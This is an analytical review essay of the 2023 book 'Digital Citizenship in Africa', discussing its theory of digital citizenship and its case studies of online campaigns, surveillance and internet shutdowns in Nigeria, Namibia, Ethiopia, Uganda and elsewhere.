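# "Digital Citizenship in Africa" (2023), edited by Tony Roberts and Tanja Bosch

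## The book and its idea of digital citizenship

*Digital Citizenship in Africa: Technologies of Agency and Repression* is a collection of essays on how people in African countries use mobile phones and the internet to take part in politics, and on how governments and companies use the same technologies to limit them. Its editors are Tony Roberts, a research fellow at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) in Britain, and Tanja Bosch, who teaches media studies at the University of Cape Town. Zed Books, an imprint of Bloomsbury, published it in July 2023 as the first volume in a series called Digital Africa. It is free to download under a licence that forbids commercial use and adapted versions.

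The book came out of the African Digital Rights Network, a group of activists and researchers that Roberts co-founded and Bosch chaired at the time. In 2021 the network had published *Digital Rights in Closing Civic Space*, a set of reports on ten countries. Civic space is the room people have to speak, organise and protest, online or offline. The reports recorded how citizens used digital tools to open it and how governments closed it. Writing for the OECD, Roberts and Bosch put the number of "digital closings" at 115, including surveillance, disinformation and internet shutdowns. The publisher still advertises Roberts and Bosch as documenting repression in ten countries, but that number fits the earlier reports better than the book's case studies.

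The book has a foreword by the anthropologist Francis Nyamnjoh, an introduction by the editors, and seven case chapters. Ayobami Ojebode and three colleagues compare two Nigerian hashtag campaigns, and Sandra Ajaja writes about feminist campaigns in Nigeria. Atnaf Brhane and Yohannes Eneyew cover Ethiopia from 1991 to 2021; Sam Phiri, Kiss Abraham and Bosch cover Zambia; and Mavis Elias and Roberts cover Namibia's 2019 election. The other two chapters, by Felicia Anthonio and Roberts on internet shutdowns and by Nanjala Nyabola on the Kiswahili language, each cover more than one country.

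In the IDS launch notice, *A new era of digital citizenship in Africa* (2023), Roberts said research had not settled how far digital technology adds to the power of citizens, the state and private companies. The editors have to define citizenship before any case can help answer that question.

### Citizenship as something people do

Roberts and Bosch start from an old disagreement about what citizenship is. Liberals see it as a status that the state grants to individuals, along with rights. Republicans, in the political theory sense, see it as a duty to take part in government. Communitarians put belonging first, and point out that an ethnic, religious or language group often means more to people than a distant political process. Roberts and Bosch side with the scholars who treat citizenship as a practice. They look at whether people take part in civic and political life, "irrespective of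 official status".

Their main reason is that the movements for women's suffrage, civil rights and labour rights succeeded because people demanded rights they lacked. A theory that begins with the state granting a status describes only the end of that process. Their view also implies that someone without papers can act as a citizen. Here the editors draw on Flores and Benmayor, who studied Latino communities in the United States where undocumented people also claimed space and rights.

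Three African scholars give this largely Western theory a different starting point. Peter Ekeh argued in 1975 that colonialism left Africans with two publics. In the "primordial" public of extended family and ethnic group, people owe duties and contributions and get identity and the security of belonging in return. The "civic" public is the state with its taxes and rights, which colonisers imposed and local elites took over. People feel no moral tie to it, so the lucky citizen takes what he can from the state and gives nothing back.

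Mahmood Mamdani, in *Citizen and Subject* (1996), traced a related split to colonial law. White settlers were citizens under modern law, while the colonised majority were subjects under customary law. Independence removed the racial part of this arrangement. The editors read Mamdani as saying that rural people in Uganda nonetheless stayed under customary authority and kept their loyalty to ethnic and religious groups.

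Nyamnjoh argued in 2006 that talk of universal rights hides a hierarchy in which race, ethnicity, class, gender and geography determine who can exercise those rights in practice. He proposed a "flexible citizenship" that would not depend on any of these factors. In his foreword, he adds a more general reason, which he calls incompleteness. He argues that no person or institution is complete and that everyone extends themselves through other people and tools, so citizenship is always a work in progress and nobody can take it for granted.

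Ekeh explains why people would stand by a member of their own group against the rest of the country, which in his scheme is a duty. Nyamnjoh wants a citizenship in which group membership no longer decides anything. The book uses both ideas, and the tension between them reappears when the editors have to say which online campaigns they approve of.

The editors also conclude from this history that digital citizenship in Africa is distinctive. The Nigerian and Ethiopian chapters give plenty of evidence of ethnic loyalty, but the book has no case from outside the continent for comparison. Yuval-Davis and Werbner, whom the editors cite, describe communities in general as often more passionate about ethnic group than about nationality. Each country has its own colonial history, but it is harder to say on this evidence whether the resulting behaviour online is particular to Africa.

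### From rights claims to platforms

The digital part of the theory comes mainly from Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert's *Being Digital Citizens* (2015). For Isin and Ruppert, a citizen is someone with the capacity to make rights claims, which are public demands for rights that the authorities deny in practice or that the law does not yet contain. On this account, someone who posts that the police must stop beating people at checkpoints is asserting that the police owe them something, not just complaining. A person becomes a digital citizen by making such claims over the internet.

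Isin and Ruppert think digital rights need both law and daily practice. Laws alone cannot deliver these rights because people have to exercise them, but exercising a right, such as by posting online, guarantees little unless it is also written into law. The editors define citizenship by practice rather than status, so a person whose claim the government ignores is still a citizen in the book's sense, but may have no remedy.

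*Digital Citizenship in a Datafied Society* (2019), by Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen, corrects earlier studies, which mostly looked at users and found that the internet empowered them. Roberts and Bosch call this correction central to their book. Users act on a few commercial platforms, and both the platforms and the security services record what they do, so states and companies help determine what digital citizenship is. The editors date the change of mood among scholars to Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. The consultancy had also worked on Kenya's 2013 election.

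### What the technology permits, and for whom

The editors use the concept of an affordance to describe what phones and platforms contribute. An affordance is an action that a technology makes possible but doesn't force anyone to take, such as pulling a door handle. Social media lets users reach a large public without a newspaper editor's consent, but the traces they leave there also make it possible to surveil them.

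This is a sensible way to avoid claiming that Twitter causes revolutions or police states. It is also a weak explanation by itself, since whatever people have done with a technology must have been possible. Readers need a country's political history to understand why people there used a technology in one way rather than another, and the editors asked contributors to provide that history.

Affordances are also of little use to people who cannot get online. Roberts and Kevin Hernandez had earlier proposed five conditions for using a technology effectively, the "five A's": availability, affordability, awareness, ability and agency. The network and the device have to exist where a person lives, and she has to be able to pay for them, know what they could do for her and have the skills to use them. She also needs agency, the power to act on all this, which she may lack if, for example, a relative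 controls the household phone. In this scheme access is a matter of degree, and low-income rural women often have the least.

The introduction's figures are a rougher guide. Roberts and Bosch cite internet penetration of 95 per cent in Nigeria and 85 per cent in Kenya, compared with less than 20 per cent in more than twenty other African countries. The Nigerian figure is hard to reconcile with the next chapter, where Ojebode and colleagues count about 136 million internet users, roughly two-thirds of the population at the time. Neither figure measures how many of those people meet the other conditions.

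### A definition that lets too much in

The editors' basic definition of digital citizenship is any use of phones or the internet to take part in civic or political life. It is deliberately neutral about what people want, so it also covers campaigns to take away the rights of another ethnic group, or of women or gay people. The editors raise this problem themselves, with the Nigerian evidence in mind. In Nigeria, #PantamiMustGo, a campaign for a minister to resign, turned into a quarrel between religions and regions, in which everyone met the definition by using Twitter to take part in politics.

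Roberts and Bosch therefore add a second term in their conclusion, "transformative digital citizenship", which means actively using digital tools to claim rights and pursue social justice. They ask for an explicit commitment to social justice and human rights.

The addition is useful because it lets a researcher keep studying a hateful hashtag as digital citizenship in the basic sense without applauding it. It is less clear who applies the test. In the Nigerian quarrel, critics said that a minister whose old sermons had supported terrorist groups could not stay in office. Defenders said that the critics were attacking Muslims and northerners. The critics could claim a right to security and the defenders a right to equal treatment, and both could profess a commitment to justice.

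International human rights law would settle the easy cases, such as a call for violence against a minority. But it cannot be the whole test, because the editors follow Isin and Ruppert in holding that people also claim rights that no law yet contains. In practice the researcher decides, so "transformative" is partly a verdict on a campaign. That seems tolerable if the researcher gives reasons. A campaign also need not succeed to be transformative, since the definition requires the pursuit of justice. The editors note that the fall of governments in Tunisia and Egypt did not bring the social change that digital activists had called for.

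Bosch and Roberts (2025) changed how they classify campaigns in *Feminist Digital Citizenship in Africa*, a later volume in the series. They kept the basic definition but sorted feminist campaigns into three kinds, adapting a scheme by the gender researcher Ineke Buskens. Conformist campaigns help people cope with injustice, reformist ones try to change laws and norms, and transformist ones challenge the underlying power structures. Their example of the reformist kind is a hashtag campaign like #MeToo, which would be transformative under the 2023 definition because it claims rights and pursues justice. The new scheme is an improvement because it requires the analyst to say what a campaign intends to change. But it treats gender justice as the agreed goal and doesn't help where the parties dispute what justice requires.

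### One term, several meanings

Some contributors use different definitions from the editors'. Brhane and Eneyew take theirs from Mossberger, Tolbert and McNeal, who in 2008 defined digital citizenship as "the ability to participate in society online" and a digital citizen as someone who uses the internet regularly and effectively. According to the editors' summary of the shutdowns chapter, Anthonio and Roberts start from rights claims, arguing that governments cut the internet because citizens are using it to claim rights and those claims have begun to have an effect. Ojebode and colleagues find three meanings in the literature: good conduct online, use of the internet for personal growth, and civic demands on government. Their two cases fit the third meaning.

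The choice of definition affects what an author finds. At the time of Ethiopia's 2005 election, less than 1 per cent of the population was online, so on an access-based definition the country had hardly any digital citizens. Yet Brhane and Eneyew report that people downloaded news and political manifestos, printed them and handed them out as leaflets, and that text messages spread calls to action. On a rights-claiming definition this was digital citizenship, and it extended well beyond those with an internet connection. Brhane and Eneyew plainly think this activity mattered, and here they too cite Isin and Ruppert on rights claims, so their account is broader than the definition they began with.

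An internet shutdown shows the same difference. A complete shutdown suspends digital citizenship for everyone in the area if the term means being able to participate online. But if it means making claims, someone who gets around the block and demands that the government lift it is still acting as a digital citizen. Comparisons across chapters have to allow for this, because the number of people connected and the number of campaigns can move in opposite directions.

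### Permission and the power to cut people off

Roberts and Bosch write that a person "does not need permission from the state to become a digital citizen". This is right in a narrow sense, since no office grants the status and a stateless person with a phone can make a rights claim as well as anyone. But in the same paragraph the editors say that people need devices, connections and skills, and that most digital citizenship takes place on corporate platforms "which can (and do) ban individuals". They conclude that private companies increasingly hold the power to enable and limit digital citizenship.

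That is a large concession, but it leaves out half the problem. A government that can order telecoms operators to switch off the network does not have to grant permission to have a veto. The veto is incomplete because, as the editors say, people always partly evade shutdowns and no shutdown lasts for ever. But it still gives the government real power over who can speak and when. The editors' claim holds for the act of demanding a right, but it is too strong for the conditions under which anyone hears the demand.

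In the foreword, Nyamnjoh makes the point about companies more strongly than the introduction does. He writes that platform citizenship lasts only as long as the provider wants. His examples are Donald Trump, whom Twitter and Facebook removed, and Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistle-blower, who lost his Facebook account. He compares citizenship to a digital subscription, which is open to everyone in principle but can lapse for those who cannot keep paying.

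Companies can also make users less visible without banning them. Nyamnjoh observes that someone with 1,000 Facebook friends may get ten likes for a post because the ranking algorithm favours whatever attracts advertising. He offers no measurements, but this mechanism is different from a shutdown, and the user may never learn of it. He warns that "corporate authoritarianism" should be questioned as much as the state. The editors' summaries indicate that the case chapters are mainly about governments, and the conclusion leaves the effects of foreign-owned platforms to future studies. The theory therefore has much less case evidence for its claims about companies than for those about the state.

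### Digital solidarity

Four months after publication the editors revised the idea in another respect. Bosch and Roberts (2023), in *Digital Citizenship and Digital Solidarity in Africa*, an essay for the website Afronomicslaw, added "digital solidarity", by which they mean people and organisations coming together online to support one another and to act collectively. They took four forms of it from the writer Felix Stalder:

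- Commons are shared resources, such as Ushahidi, a Kenyan project that maps reports from crises and elections.
- Assemblies are participatory online meetings for advocacy. The example is the SOS Coalition, which campaigned to save public broadcasting in South Africa.
- Swarms gather fast around one event. #FeesMustFall, the South African student protest of 2015, was a swarm, and so was the Nigerian campaign against police brutality.
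- Weak networks are loose groups that people join and leave as their interests change, for instance on WhatsApp.

Bosch and Roberts think that swarms and weak networks fit the book's cases best. The essay also clarifies the basic definition of digital citizenship by excluding online commerce. The introduction had left this unclear by including people's "social, economic and political interactions".

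The essay mainly changes the unit of analysis from the individual to the group. Isin and Ruppert's theory explains how one person becomes a citizen by making a claim, and the five A's describe what one person needs. Neither explains why a hundred thousand posts in a week can make a government act when a hundred thousand separate complaints would not. The book's cases were collective from the start, so the essay brings the theory into line with them. It also prompts readers to ask whether each campaign had any organisation that could keep up the pressure once the hashtag stopped trending.

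A campaign does not deserve support just because its members show solidarity. The Nigerian minister's supporters also formed a swarm, and Bosch and Roberts acknowledge that the WhatsApp groups in which people organise and help one another also spread hate speech. In the essay, they repeat the requirement of human rights and social justice, but they apply it to "digital citizenship" rather than "transformative digital citizenship", a few lines after defining "digital citizenship" neutrally.

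## Online campaigns in Nigeria and Namibia

Some online campaigns force a government to give way, while others split into rival camps. Ojebode and colleagues asked whether ethnic and religious loyalties explain the difference in Nigeria, where politics often divides the mainly Muslim north from the more Christian south. They compared two on Twitter. #ENDSARS, in October 2020, demanded an end to the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS), a police unit that Nigerians accused of illegal arrests, killings and sexual harassment. The government dissolved the unit. #PantamiMustGo, in April 2021, called on Isa Pantami, the communications minister, to resign over his old sermons, but the government kept him in office.

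### Counting sides and words

The team used Tags, a free tool that saves tweets to a Google spreadsheet, to collect 85,465 #ENDSARS tweets between 19 October and 26 November 2020 and 121,432 tweets about Pantami between 16 April and 2 May 2021. The team coded the twenty most common hashtags in each collection, which made up almost four-fifths of all hashtag uses, by the side they supported.

In the #ENDSARS tweets, 96 per cent of the uses of the top twenty hashtags (122,746 of 127,423) backed the protest, and none of the twenty opposed it. The tweets about Pantami were far more divided. Hashtags calling for his resignation made up 45 per cent of uses, and hashtags against it made up 32 per cent. Another 14 per cent promoted other causes, such as removing President Muhammadu Buhari, and nearly 7 per cent called for the break-up of Nigeria.

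The researchers also counted words for regions, ethnic groups and religions. "Religion" appears 24 times in the #ENDSARS tweets and 1,873 times in the Pantami tweets. Adjusted for the size of each collection, that is 2.8 uses per 10,000 #ENDSARS tweets and 154 per 10,000 Pantami tweets, or about 55 times as many. People also used the words differently in the two collections. One #ENDSARS supporter told protesters not to let anyone divide them by religion or ethnicity, while a defender of Pantami called any northerner who opposed Pantami a mischief-maker.

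There was clearly more religious argument about Pantami than about #ENDSARS, but the difference was probably smaller than the numbers suggest. The team collected the #ENDSARS tweets by searching for the protesters' own slogan, which opponents had less reason to use, while the Pantami search picked up both sides. The authors say Tags is random enough to be fairly representative, because two simultaneous searches for the same keyword returned different tweets. This shows the samples vary, but not that they represent Nigerian Twitter.

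The word counts are also a crude measure of division, and the hashtags are better evidence that people took sides. The regional, ethnic and religious words together appear about 7,000 times in the Pantami tweets, so at most 6 per cent of those tweets contain one. "Hausa", the name of one of the north's two main ethnic groups, appears only six times, even though the quarrel was about a northern minister.

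### Did division decide the outcome?

Ojebode and colleagues conclude that Nigerians unite online when an issue does not offend their ethnic or religious loyalties, and that the government may then be wary of ignoring them. But the government announced the end of SARS on 11 October 2020, eight days before the collection of tweets began, so the tweets can't show that unity won this concession. They show how united the campaign was after it had won its main demand, in weeks when people were angry about the shooting of protesters at the Lekki toll gate in Lagos on 20 October.

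The order of events is a problem in the Pantami case too. According to the chapter, the government's statement of support gave impetus to #IStandWithPantami, which then trended alongside the calls for him to go. Some of the division may therefore have been a result of the government's decision rather than a reason for it.

The campaigns also differed in ways that had nothing to do with ethnicity. #ENDSARS became a mass street protest, while the chapter describes nothing comparable against Pantami. The government could close the police unit that #ENDSARS targeted and open another, as it did when it replaced SARS with a Special Weapons and Tactics team (SWAT). To sack Pantami, Buhari would have had to give up an ally and admit that a man with a record of praising terrorists had been running a ministry. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

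Nigerians were less united behind #ENDSARS than they appeared on Twitter. People in some northern cities demonstrated in support of SARS, at times violently, but they were barely visible on the platform. This may be partly because many of those who disagreed with the campaign weren't using Twitter.

The authors are more persuasive on how the argument over Pantami changed. Many of his critics did not clearly distinguish Islam from Islamist terrorism, which let his defenders present the campaign as an attack on Muslims. The authors advise activists to choose their framing carefully, though they concede that nobody could have kept religion out of a dispute about a sheikh's sermons. They also argue that citizens who side with the government can close civic space by overwhelming and silencing others. Their figures show a large counter-campaign, but hashtags for his resignation outnumbered those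 against it by 29,316 to 20,732. The calls for him to resign stopped trending after the government backed him, which suggests that they faded at least as much because people gave up as because opponents silenced them.

### What #ENDSARS won

After dissolving SARS, the government accepted five further demands: the release of arrested protesters, justice and compensation for victims of police brutality, an independent body to oversee investigations, psychological evaluation and retraining of SARS officers, and higher police pay. States also set up judicial panels with youth representatives. Lagos opened its panel on 19 October 2020 (the chapter misprints the year as 2021), the day before the Lekki shootings.

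Ojebode and colleagues describe this as "government–youth collective action", which is generous given what else they report. After the protests, police arrested and beat young people whose phones showed they had taken part, and the authorities confiscated passports. Ojebode and colleagues say the panels led to an end to these arrests. They document that the government agreed to the five demands, but not that it met them. Dissolving the squad required only an announcement, but the rest required money, prosecutions and years of work.

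In November 2021 the Lagos panel reported that soldiers had shot unarmed protesters at Lekki, and called the killings a massacre "in context". The Lagos state government rejected the panel's findings on the deaths. In July 2024 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that Nigeria had violated protesters' rights at Lekki and awarded compensation to three applicants.

### Women's leadership and the claim of greater success

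Ajaja treats #ENDSARS as part of a growth in women's online activism. She pairs it with #BringBackOurGirls, the campaign for the 276 schoolgirls whom the Islamist group Boko Haram kidnapped from Chibok, in north-east Nigeria, in April 2014. Her framework combines the five A's of access with cyberfeminism, the idea that women can use digital technology to organise against male domination and challenge gender roles. She draws on published research, news reports and campaigners' own accounts, but does not conduct interviews or count posts.

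This evidence is enough to show that women had leading roles. Oby Ezekwesili, a former government minister, led the first #BringBackOurGirls march in Abuja on 30 April 2014, and the hashtag was trending worldwide by May. During #ENDSARS, the Feminist Coalition raised more than 80 million naira for protesters' food, legal help and medical care, and published how it spent the money. A photograph of Aisha Yesufu, a #BringBackOurGirls leader, protesting in a hijab became a symbol of #ENDSARS.

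#ENDSARS was less clearly a feminist campaign. Its central demand was to stop police abuse, and although SARS officers had sexually harassed women, Ajaja says they also brutalised young men. She writes that women predominantly led the protest, but also that it started with no central leadership. It seems safer to say that feminists organised much of the support for a broader movement.

In her conclusion, Ajaja attributes the rise in women's digital citizenship to better access to technology, more rights violations, and the relative safety of online spaces. In her introduction, she instead lists access, awareness of rights, and feminist consciousness. Better access is a plausible cause, but she gives no figures for women's internet use over time and describes rural women as still largely excluded. Rights violations alone cannot explain the timing, since the government created SARS in 1992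 and the hashtag dated from 2017.

Safety is the weakest of the three. Tweeting is less dangerous than standing in front of soldiers, and women could speak online without the permission of the older men who dominate Nigerian politics. But the authorities used online activity against people. Ajaja reports accusations that the government froze the bank accounts of protest leaders. Ojebode and colleagues found that some users had deleted their #ENDSARS tweets. The researchers anonymised the tweets they quoted in case the people who wrote them came to harm.

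Ajaja also claims that the two campaigns were "significantly more successful than the offline patriarchal demonstrations that preceded them". She doesn't say which demonstrations she means or what they failed to win, so readers can't make the comparison. She does describe one earlier street protest, the 1929 women's revolt at Aba, in which at least fifty women died. That protest was hardly patriarchal, and it led the British to change how they governed the region. Both modern campaigns also held street protests, so whatever they won did not come from online activism alone.

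The two campaigns also had different results. #ENDSARS got its original demand within about a week of the start of the 2020 protests, but not the jobs and good government that protesters later called for. #BringBackOurGirls demanded the return of all the girls. Ajaja credits it with the return of more than 100, although elsewhere in the chapter she says the government was unable to negotiate their release. The main releases came in October 2016 and May 2017, after talks between the government and Boko Haram. More than 80 of the girls were still missing ten years after the kidnapping. The campaign probably made it harder for the government to forget them, but it had no control over Boko Haram, and the publicity may have made the hostages more valuable to their captors.

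### Who could take part in Namibia

Elias and Roberts judge results more systematically. They used press reports, social media posts and interviews to study how Namibians used social media to hold politicians to account during the November 2019 national election. The ruling party, SWAPO, had won every national election since the end of South African rule, but youth unemployment stood at 46 per cent and many younger voters had no memory of the liberation struggle.

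Their framework has three steps:

1. They use the five A's to ask who has the means to take part.
2. They ask who starts and controls the process, the government from above or citizens from below.
3. They ask what the process achieves, using three tests from the OECD. Transparency means that people can find out what the state has promised and done. Answerability means that they can make it justify its actions, and enforceability that they can punish it for falling short.

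The framework separates being heard from getting results, which the two Nigerian chapters tend to treat as the same thing. Elias and Roberts take this distinction from the political scientist Jonathan Fox, who says that accountability needs "teeth" as well as "voice".

Few Namibians had a voice online. The chapter puts internet users at 31 per cent of the population in 2019, though it also gives estimates ranging from a quarter to more than 40 per cent. In a country of about 2.5 million people, there were 630,000 active Facebook users and 46,000 Twitter users. Twitter users were less than 2 per cent of the population, and about 70 per cent of them were men. Many rural areas had no fast mobile data, so a trending hashtag was a poor guide to what most voters thought.

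The government's own use of the internet did little to make up for this. SWAPO campaigned under the hashtag #WeHaveHeardYou, but Elias and Roberts found no evidence that the party had acted on what it heard. President Hage Geingob had declared his assets and urged members of parliament to do the same, but many declared few assets or none, and the government never put the register of assets online.

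Online petitions were no more successful. Shortly before the election, *The Namibian* newspaper revealed that three electronic voting machines had gone missing after the electoral commission lent them to SWAPO in 2017. A petition against using such machines gathered 2,786 signatures. The commission issued a guarded press release that did not explain where the machines were or who was responsible. A petition on the FishRot corruption scandal gathered almost 20,000 signatures but received no official reply.

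### The leak, the press and the hashtag

Elias and Roberts think FishRot is the only case in which digital citizens got a response. Two weeks before the vote, WikiLeaks published some 30,000 documents from a whistleblower at Samherji, an Icelandic fishing company. The documents implicated senior SWAPO figures in trading fishing quotas for bribes. *Namibia's Fishrot trial will test the scales of justice*, from the Institute for Security Studies, puts the bribes at about US$10 million. The justice minister, Sacky Shanghala, and the fisheries minister, Bernhardt Esau, resigned.

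Elias and Roberts say they cannot measure how much social media contributed, but judge its influence "not insignificant". The dates suggest its role was smaller than that. WikiLeaks released the files on 12 November 2019 and the presidency announced the resignations the next day, which left little time for a petition or a hashtag to build pressure. Elias and Roberts cite a Facebook post with 954 likes and 338 comments as one example of public anger, but the post reported that the ministers had resigned, so the comments cannot have caused the resignations.

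The whistleblower and the reporters who worked on his documents showed who had paid whom, which nobody else could have done. The missing voting machines are a useful comparison because they came up in the same election, on the same platforms, and also prompted a newspaper story and a petition. But there was no cache of documents to show what had happened, and nobody lost a job. Social media may still have mattered in the FishRot case because party leaders knew that the story would spread and that the election was two weeks away. It also helped the story reach Namibians abroad and helped keep up demands for a trial.

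The leak met the OECD's test of transparency. The resignations served partly as an answer and partly as a penalty, but the presidency thanked both men for their patriotism. Voters also had a chance to penalise SWAPO, and its share of the vote fell from 80 to 65 per cent, its first decline at a national election. But unemployment and older corruption complaints were also issues, and the party still won comfortably.

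### Seven years without a verdict

Elias and Roberts expected the courts to deal with FishRot before an election in 2023, and expected another election in 2027. But Namibia elects its president and parliament every five years, so the next vote was in November 2024 and the following one is due in 2029. The FishRot trial had not begun by the 2024 vote, in which SWAPO's Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah won the presidency and the party fell from 63 to 51 of the 96 elected seats in parliament.

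The Fishrot trial still hadn't begun by late October 2026, almost seven years after the first arrests. Ten people, including Shanghala and Esau, face charges such as racketeering, fraud and corruption. The trial was due to start on 5 August 2025, but was delayed after what Global Anticorruption Blog's *Justice for Fishrot Victims Once More Delayed* (2025) called a "last-minute legal maneuver". The court then chose 9 March 2026, according to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), but the trial didn't start then either. Some of the accused now want it to begin. NAMPA's *Esau pleads for Fishrot trial to begin* (2026) reported in April that Esau's lawyer had asked the court to start despite the pending applications, noting that his client was 68.

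On 19 October the court again postponed a hearing, this time on a request by Ricardo Gustavo, another of the accused, for more detail about the charges. The new date is 11 November, according to allAfrica. Shanghala and three co-accused have asked the High Court to halt their prosecution while it considers a broad challenge to the investigation. They want the court to bar evidence from Jóhannes Stefánsson, the whistleblower whose files started the case. A lawyer for the state argued in September that the application was the latest in a series of attempts to delay the trial, allAfrica reported. The judge said he would rule by 3 February 2027.

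## How governments restrict online politics in Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia

Namibia's government mostly ignored its critics online, but the governments of Ethiopia, Uganda and Zambia have cut off people's internet access and arrested some of them for what they posted. Brhane and Eneyew follow Ethiopia over thirty years, long enough to see how much changed under new leaders.

### Ethiopia before and after the 2005 election

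The Ethiopian People's Revolutionary Democratic Front (EPRDF), a coalition of former guerrillas, took power in 1991. It ended pre-publication censorship, and by early 2005 publishers had brought out 401 newspapers. It also organised politics around ethnicity. The 1995 constitution gives sovereignty to the country's "nations, nationalities and peoples" rather than its citizens. Brhane and Eneyew want it amended to reduce ethnicity's role in public life.

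The state had its own network before most Ethiopians could get online. Woredanet, named after the *woreda* or district, connected Addis Ababa by satellite to 11 regional and 550 district administrations. The government also planned to give local officials email and web access, but dropped both because the satellite lacked the capacity. It kept the videoconferences in which ministers instructed the districts. Schoolnet, from 2003, broadcast recorded lessons to 775 secondary schools. It gave pupils in remote areas the same lessons as those in towns, and it also carried political education for teachers and officials. Brhane and Eneyew describe this as digital citizenship imposed from above. It was hardly citizenship under the rights-claiming definition, since the government built neither network for people to make demands.

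In 2005 Ethiopia's ruling party, the EPRDF, allowed a much freer election and did worse than it expected. When people protested over delayed results, the government suspended text messaging on 6 June and kept it off for about two years. In May 2006 it began blocking news sites and blogs. Officials blamed the disruptions on technical faults. Few people were online, so the loss of text messages probably mattered far more than the blocked websites. Between 2008 and 2012 the government passed new laws on the media, terrorism, civil society and telecoms fraud, and it used the terrorism law to jail journalists and opposition politicians.

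### Zone9 and the evidence on surveillance

In May 2012 a group of activists and bloggers, including Brhane, visited political prisoners at Kality prison. The journalist Reeyot Alemu told them that the prison had eight zones and that inmates called the country outside "Zone9", because it was a prison too. The visitors used the name for their blogging collective, which campaigned on Facebook and Twitter for the release of political prisoners and for the government to respect its constitution.

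The authorities arrested six members in 2014 and charged them with terrorism. The accusations included working with a banned organisation and training journalists and activists in digital security. Brhane, one of the six, spent 18 months in prison before his acquittal.

Brhane and Eneyew call the group "very moderate". Brhane was a member, so this is partly his view of his own group, and the book mentions his imprisonment only in the notes on contributors. But the facts of the case support the description. The group asked the state to obey its constitution, which is a very modest demand, and the prosecutors treated lessons in avoiding surveillance as a sign of terrorism.

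The evidence on telecom surveillance is thinner. Brhane and Eneyew rely on *They Know Everything We Do*, a 2014 Human Rights Watch report on how the government used its control of the phone and internet system to restrict privacy, speech and assembly. They add that the authorities intercepted communications without warrants, despite a constitutional right to privacy. They don't explain how the interception worked or how many people it affected, but a later volume in the series takes up the subject. Ethiopia's telecoms monopoly must have made interception easier, because officials had only one company to deal with. In the chapter's clearest individual case, which didn't depend on wiretaps, a court convicted the activist Yonatan Tesfaye under the terrorism law over a Facebook post.

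### Protest, reform and renewed shutdowns

In 2014 students in the Oromia region began protesting against a plan to expand Addis Ababa into surrounding farmland. Activists organised under the hashtag #OromoProtests, and in August 2016 the movement spread to Amhara, the second most populous region. The government cut the internet nationwide for two days to contain the protests. Under a later state of emergency, the government banned people from posting anything that might create misunderstanding and sent about 10,000 detainees to camps for "reform" training. Despite these measures, Prime Minister Hailemariam Desalegn resigned in 2018.

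His successor, Abiy Ahmed, unblocked more than 200 websites and replaced the laws on terrorism, the media and civil society. Between 2011 and 2022 the share of Ethiopians online rose from 1.1 to 21.1 per cent. But Abiy's government cut the internet in June 2019, after the assassination of senior army and regional officials, and again for more than two weeks in 2020, after the murder of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa. War broke out in the Tigray region that November, and by August 2022 an internet blackout there had lasted nearly two years. Each side blamed the other, and the state operator accused Tigrayan forces of wrecking its equipment.

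Abiy had changed the laws his predecessors used against critics but kept the power to shut down the network, which requires little more than an order and an operator willing to obey it. He also had a better excuse than the government of 2005, because ethnic media and activists who had helped bring down the old leadership were now inflaming violence. Hundreds of people died in the unrest after Hachalu's murder.

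### How a shutdown works

Anthonio and Roberts wrote the book's main account of internet shutdowns. Anthonio runs #KeepItOn, a campaign against shutdowns at the advocacy group Access Now, so she is both a leading opponent of shutdowns and one of the people who count them. She and Roberts define a shutdown as any deliberate disruption, from a national blackout to a block on one app.

| Type | What people lose | Example |
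|---|---|---|
| National | All internet access in the country | Uganda, January 2021 |
| Regional | All access in one area | Tigray, from November 2020 |
| Single platform | One website or app | Twitter in Nigeria, from June 2021 |
| Mobile only | Internet on phones, while fixed lines still work | Niger, ten days after its 2021 election |
| Throttling | Enough speed to use social media | Jammu and Kashmir, India, until February 2021 |

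Few people in Africa have a fixed line, so a mobile shutdown leaves only a small minority connected. Throttling is the hardest type of shutdown to prove because it looks like an ordinary bad connection.

Governments usually order the restrictions, and phone companies and internet providers carry them out. Anthonio and Roberts therefore hold the companies partly responsible, citing United Nations principles that require businesses to respect human rights. They suggest that campaigners may sometimes have more success with a company than with the government.

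The chapter's table lists 118 shutdowns in 36 African countries from 2016 to 2021. The chapter's opening gives 120 in 34 countries, but the table's rows add up to 118 and 36. Ethiopia had 22 shutdowns, seven of them national, and Algeria was next with 11. These totals are a rough measure, since a one-day block can count as much as a months-long blackout. They also include a few attacks by third parties, in Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire, that no government ordered.

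Anthonio and Roberts warn that artificial intelligence is making shutdowns more precise, with software that automatically searches for keywords and picks out sites to block. Their example is Allot, an Israeli company that sells equipment for deep packet inspection. Deep packet inspection examines the data passing through a network, so an operator can block particular content or apps and keep detailed logs of what people do online. Tanzania's government used Allot's equipment to disrupt Twitter, WhatsApp and Telegram before the October 2020 election. This is good evidence of selective blocking, but deep packet inspection can work on fixed rules, and Anthonio and Roberts give no case in which artificial intelligence selected the targets.

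### Uganda's 2021 election and Nigeria's Twitter ban

A few days before Uganda voted on 14 January 2021, the communications regulator told providers to block Facebook, Twitter, WhatsApp, the Google app store and several services for getting round blocks. On the eve of the vote, the government cut off all internet access for four days. Ugandans lost mobile payments and online banking as well as news of the election. The government cited national security. President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, also said that he had blocked Facebook because it had suspended pro-government accounts. Facebook had said these accounts were covertly manipulating debate. Uganda was still blocking the site in 2025, according to Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026).

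Nigeria's government banned Twitter on 4 June 2021, just after the company deleted a post by President Buhari. The ban lasted seven months. Activists suspected that Buhari also wanted to silence the kind of dissent that had spread during #ENDSARS the year before, which seems plausible but is hard to prove. In both countries, a company removed something from the government's side and the government responded by blocking the platform for everyone. The editors' warning about corporate power applies, since neither government would have had this grievance if private firms did not decide what stays online, but the governments were responsible for the blocks.

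### Getting round a shutdown and going to court

Despite threats of prosecution, many Nigerians got around the ban by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a connection through another country. A VPN can get around a block on one platform but doesn't work when there is no connection at all. During full shutdowns, Anthonio and Roberts say, people in African countries have mostly turned to satellite links, which are expensive, or foreign SIM cards, which are insecure. Activists also monitor and publicise shutdowns, and increasingly challenge them in court.

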